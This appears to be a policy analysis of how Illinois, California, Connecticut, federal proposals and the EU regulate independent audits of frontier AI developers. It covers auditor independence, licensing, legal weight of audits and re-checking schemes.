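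Since the developer writes the framework, the auditor mostly checks whether the developer kept its own promises and doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe. For example, if the developer promised to test each model for biological weapons risks before release, the auditor can check that the test was done. An easy test may be enough if the framework doesn't specify how hard it must be.

Under the Illinois Act, an auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. An accounting firm could probably meet this condition by hiring consultants. To protect independence, the Act forbids an audit if either the auditor or the developer has a "financial interest" in the other, a term it doesn't define. The developer can pay for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result. Illinois does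 not license auditors or approve the developer's choice of auditor.

Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though the developer can limit note-taking and make them read sensitive material on its premises. A lead auditor signs the report, which must list everyone who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted version, so they would struggle to tell a careful audit from a careless one.

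A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The first fine would be at most 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered, and could be less than the price of a thorough audit. Bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to comply. The state can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so an honest auditor may give the attorney general evidence for a case against its client, which is another reason for developers to prefer a lenient auditor.

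### How many auditors could qualify

The Illinois law will probably cover five to ten developers at first, most likely including Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A few other large technology companies have enough revenue and would be covered if they had trained a large enough model. The number should become clearer in 2027, when covered developers must file disclosure statements and a state agency must publish a list of those developers.

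Some important developers could fall outside the law. It would not cover a startup that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has little revenue, or a company that found a way to train powerful models with less computing power.

The audits shouldn't require an enormous workforce. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI takes about two person-years. If a compliance audit took twice as much, auditing ten developers would take 40 person-years annually. Faculty alone has about 400 staff, though many do other work.

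Independent auditors may be harder to find. The six organizations in Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluation programs are obvious candidates, but many already have ties to the developers they would audit. How many could qualify depends on what "financial interest" means and on whether the state or the developers adopt stricter rules.

| Ties that would disqualify an auditor | Excluded at Anthropic | Excluded at OpenAI |
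|---|---|---|
| An investment | Goodfire, if Anthropic still holds its stake | None publicly known |
| An investment or a large commercial partnership | Goodfire, Accenture | None publicly known |
| Either of these, or a current evaluation role | Goodfire, Accenture, METR, SecureBio | Apollo, Goodfire, METR, Transluce |

The strictest rule would leave each company with two of the six organizations to choose from. Anthropic could choose between Apollo and Transluce, which relies partly on donations from Anthropic employees. OpenAI could choose between Accenture's Faculty and SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks.

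The Act probably doesn't bar embedded evaluators from becoming auditors. It doesn't mention them, and it allows developers to pay their auditors, so a fee alone can't be a forbidden interest. But there is a good argument for excluding them, because a framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess its risks. An embedded evaluator that became the auditor would therefore be checking its own work.

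Accounting firms could fill the gap. The Big Four have been wary of giving complete assurance over a model, but Illinois requires a check of documents and internal controls against written commitments, which is closer to their usual work. One frontier developer would also be a tiny part of a Big Four firm's business, so the firm would lose little by giving it a bad report. The partners in charge of that client may be more reluctant, as they were at Arthur Andersen with Enron.

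If this happens, the organization that signs the required audit may not be the one whose judgment people trust most. A Big Four firm could confirm that a developer followed its framework, while METR, with no legal mandate, judged whether the framework was adequate. The law would then reduce METR's share of audit fees but might barely affect its reputation.

### California decides who may sell audits

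California enacted two laws on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary mark of quality, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register.

Under SB 813, a state agency can designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria, and doesn't require any company to hire a designated auditor. Designated auditors can charge "reasonable market rates" but can't depend on the company that hires them for their operations or management. Every year they must report changes to their methods and to any funding that could affect their independence.

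AB 1405 is stricter. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses that term for audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses it the same way, a nonprofit could still study a model without registering.

Registration fees could be a heavy expense for small audit firms. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $50,000 a year. A small firm charging $1,950 per audit, the price of a basic bias audit in New York, would have to sell 26 audits a year to cover the fee, while a large firm could easily afford it. The state could avoid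 burdening small firms by basing fees on revenue or paying part of the program's cost itself.

Licensed accountants also get an advantage. Those who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of AB 1405's rules on reporting and independence, because the state's accountancy board already regulates them. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but an accounting license doesn't show that its holder knows anything about AI.

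Registered auditors can't seek or negotiate a job with a company while auditing it. Earlier drafts also barred them from accepting a job there within 12 months of finishing the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Legislators dropped both bans and kept a general rule against relationships that could impair an auditor's judgment. An auditor could therefore start job talks with a company soon after finishing its audit. Given how rating analysts treated their future employers, this is a real weakness, although the bans would also have shrunk an already small pool of experts.

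### What a passed audit is worth in court

If a Connecticut patient takes a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice and sues the vendor, Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) would let the vendor show the court that a state-approved organization had verified the model. The verification would have to cover that kind of harm, so a check for privacy problems wouldn't help.

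The vendor would lose this right if it had acted recklessly, misled the verifier, or ignored a correction the verifier required. It also couldn't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, calls this "evidentiary support" a meaningful incentive for companies to take part. That may be true, but the Act only lets a court consider the evidence and doesn't specify how much weight it should carry. A company might have been able to present an ordinary audit as evidence of care even without the Act.

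California makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm if the audit followed a standard identified under SB 813. An early draft would have given developers much more protection by requiring courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

Suppose, using invented odds, that the chatbot vendor has a 5% chance of facing the $2 million lawsuit and, if sued, a 50% chance of losing. If presenting an audit lowers the chance of losing to 40%, the audit saves $10,000 on average. If a legal presumption lowers it to 20%, the saving is $30,000. A $10,000 saving would justify buying the $4,000 certificate from the earlier example but not the $24,000 study of the hospital. A $30,000 saving would justify either, but the vendor would have little reason to choose the better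 study if both earned the same presumption.

The weaker rule may therefore produce better audits. When a court can decide how much weight to give an audit, the patient's lawyer has a reason to show that the auditor was careless, and a thorough audit will withstand that better than a cheap one. Few other people have both the motive and the legal power to examine an audit so closely. This should raise the chance that somebody exposes a false report, which is *d* in the reputation model.

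Connecticut's pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031 and can include at most five verifiers. That cap guarantees a fairly concentrated market, since five firms with equal shares have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 2,000, and unequal shares or fewer firms would raise it. Applicants propose their own definitions of acceptable risk and ways to measure it. The state can suspend a verifier if a serious flaw in its methods leads to a model it approved causing the harm the verifier was meant to prevent.

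Connecticut probably won't learn much from the first evaluation of its pilot, which is due by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the program starts. By then, the verifiers may have approved too few models for anyone to tell whether verified models cause less harm. According to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), a university institute must report the results a month after the evaluation is due.

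### Federal bills and the European Union

Congress had not passed a national audit requirement by early December 2026. Kalkar and colleagues describe two proposals that relied on private verifiers. The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July, would have required organizations licensed through the Commerce Department to assess large developers every six months. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June discussion draft, also proposed audits twice a year, by verifiers that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license, and would have overridden some state laws.

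The June draft would also have protected verifiers from lawsuits except over willful misconduct. That would have made it much easier for small nonprofits to enter the market, since one large claim could ruin them. But it would also have removed one of the few financial penalties for careless work.

A developer can comply with the Illinois Act by following a designated federal law instead, but only if that law's audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent.

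The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", but doesn't require an outside evaluator. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have searched and found nobody qualified. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

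The exception for a shortage of evaluators is useful while the market is small, because developers don't have to hire somebody unsuitable. It could also become a loophole if developers don't search hard. Illinois has no such exception, so a developer there may have to accept a weak auditor or break the law.

The AI Act could also help auditors of smaller systems. Kalkar and colleagues note that the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to share information with companies that build on them. That could give the auditor of a hospital chatbot some evidence about the underlying model that testing the chatbot can't provide.

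### Strict and loose licensing

Strict licensing can keep out bad auditors, but it can also protect the firms that already have a license. Three credit rating agencies kept most of their market for decades after American regulators recognized them. Loose rules can let bad auditors in. New York's hiring law let in almost anyone, including an auditor that used random numbers as applicants' scores.

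Suppose 25 firms want to audit AI companies. Five are careful, and 20 would give any client an easy pass. A strict licensing process admits three of the careful firms and one of the others. A loose process admits all five careful firms and ten of the others.

| | Careful firms licensed | Easy-pass firms licensed, on average | Chance of an easy pass if a regulator picks a licensed firm at random |
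|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Loose | 5 | 10 | 67% |

The strict process has a larger advantage if a regulator assigns the auditors than if companies choose them, because a company that wants an easy pass needs to find only one firm that will sell it. The chance that at least one such firm gets through the strict process is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Strict licensing has also excluded two careful firms. A state that lets companies choose their auditors therefore gets less protection from licensing than the number of rejected applicants suggests.

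The choice of licensing criteria affects who can enter the market as much as how strict the criteria are. If California required previous experience of auditing frontier developers, only firms that those developers had already allowed to audit them could qualify. Illinois avoids this by accepting firms that hire the right experts. Ohio's HB 628, a bill introduced in December 2025, would let the state revoke a verifier's license if its methods became obsolete, which would make it harder for a well-known firm to rely on its past work.

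Established companies may also influence the criteria. SB 813 requires California's agency to set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, and to consult auditors as appropriate. These engineers and auditors know the subject better than most officials do, but they also have reason to favor rules that benefit their own companies.

Testing auditors' skills would be better than judging their credentials. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests like those used for forensic laboratories. A regulator could plant ten flaws in a model and license firms that find at least seven. If a good firm finds each flaw 80% of the time and a weak one 40%, about 88% of good firms would pass and only 5% of weak ones. A newcomer could prove its skill this way without a developer's permission. But the test wouldn't show whether a firm would report what it found about a paying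 client, and planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

### Assigned auditors, government tests and re-checks

Licensing still lets companies choose a lenient auditor. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors itself. Random assignment was part of the reform that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. It would work best for routine audits, which many firms can do.

British financial regulators use a more limited version. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent expert review of a company at the company's expense. An AI regulator with this power could leave most audits alone and order a second audit when a report looked suspicious.

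Governments can run some tests better than private firms because officials can use classified knowledge of nuclear weapons or cyberattacks and don't need the developer's business. Private evaluators could then concentrate on company procedures, ordinary product harms and new research methods. But a government tester might face political pressure, and because nobody else would run the same tests, anything it missed might go unnoticed. Giving private evaluators a summary of the government's methods would reduce that risk without revealing the most dangerous details.

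Government auditors also need the legal power to get evidence. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's auditor general had trouble examining software used by the state's unemployment agency, because the agency relied on an outside developer and didn't supply credible, complete and timely data. A frontier developer could withhold evidence much more easily if its cooperation were voluntary.

Re-checking auditors' work is probably the most useful addition to the current laws, because it doesn't require many evaluators or a government that can test everything. If a regulator re-examined one audit in five and always caught a false report when it looked, *d*, the chance of catching a false report, would be at least 0.2. In the simple model, an auditor with only three clients could still profit from lying at that rate, so a regulator of frontier audits would have to check more than one in three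 or impose large penalties. With ten developers, checking half would mean five re-checks a year.

Illinois would have to change its law to do this well. Its officials would need the unredacted reports and the auditors' notes, and probably a chance to question the developer's staff. Developers must keep the unredacted reports while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so the main evidence will at least exist.

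### Whether mandates are premature

Some critics think governments are requiring audits before anyone knows how to do them properly. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement on the main risks. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" at a hearing, according to Citizen Portal. She argued that a register without clear standards would lead to questionable audits and create distrust.

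The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its argument is good. A registration number on an advertisement could make a bad auditor look approved by the state. California's agency should make clear that registration doesn't measure skill, or require auditors to pass a proficiency test.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules can entrench ineffective policies, while delay leaves people exposed to serious risks. California's earlier frontier law is meant to reduce this problem by making developers disclose more about how they manage risk. But developers may not let outsiders check those disclosures unless they have to, and few firms will train staff for audits that nobody is required to buy. Illinois gave the market about 18 months to prepare.

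The objection is strongest against laws that would prescribe the content of technical tests, because those tests could soon be out of date. It is weaker against Illinois's law, which requires developers to update their frameworks and auditors to check whether developers followed them. Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised even if the science of AI risk is unsettled.

### Whether audits make developers look safer than they are

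This flexibility answers some critics' objections but worries others, because a developer could write an undemanding framework, follow it perfectly and announce that it had passed an independent audit. Many people would take that to mean its models were safe. A developer with a more ambitious framework might miss one of its own deadlines and look worse.

Kalkar and colleagues warn that a system built around developers' priorities can look independent while evaluators work largely on developers' terms. They quote a survey that describes an evaluation limited to what the developer chooses to show as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". Their concern is reasonable, because neither SB 813 nor the Illinois Act requires an auditor to decide whether society should accept the risk a developer is taking.

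Even a narrow audit could catch a developer that falsely claimed to have run a test. The main danger is that the public will think the audit covered more than it did. Kalkar and colleagues propose a standard public statement for each evaluation, listing what the evaluator examined, the result and the limitations. They would also let evaluators report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer couldn't earn a pass by withholding information.

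Illinois already requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, though developers can redact parts of the report. It could also require the summary to state, next to the result, that the developer wrote the framework and that the auditor did not judge whether the models were safe.
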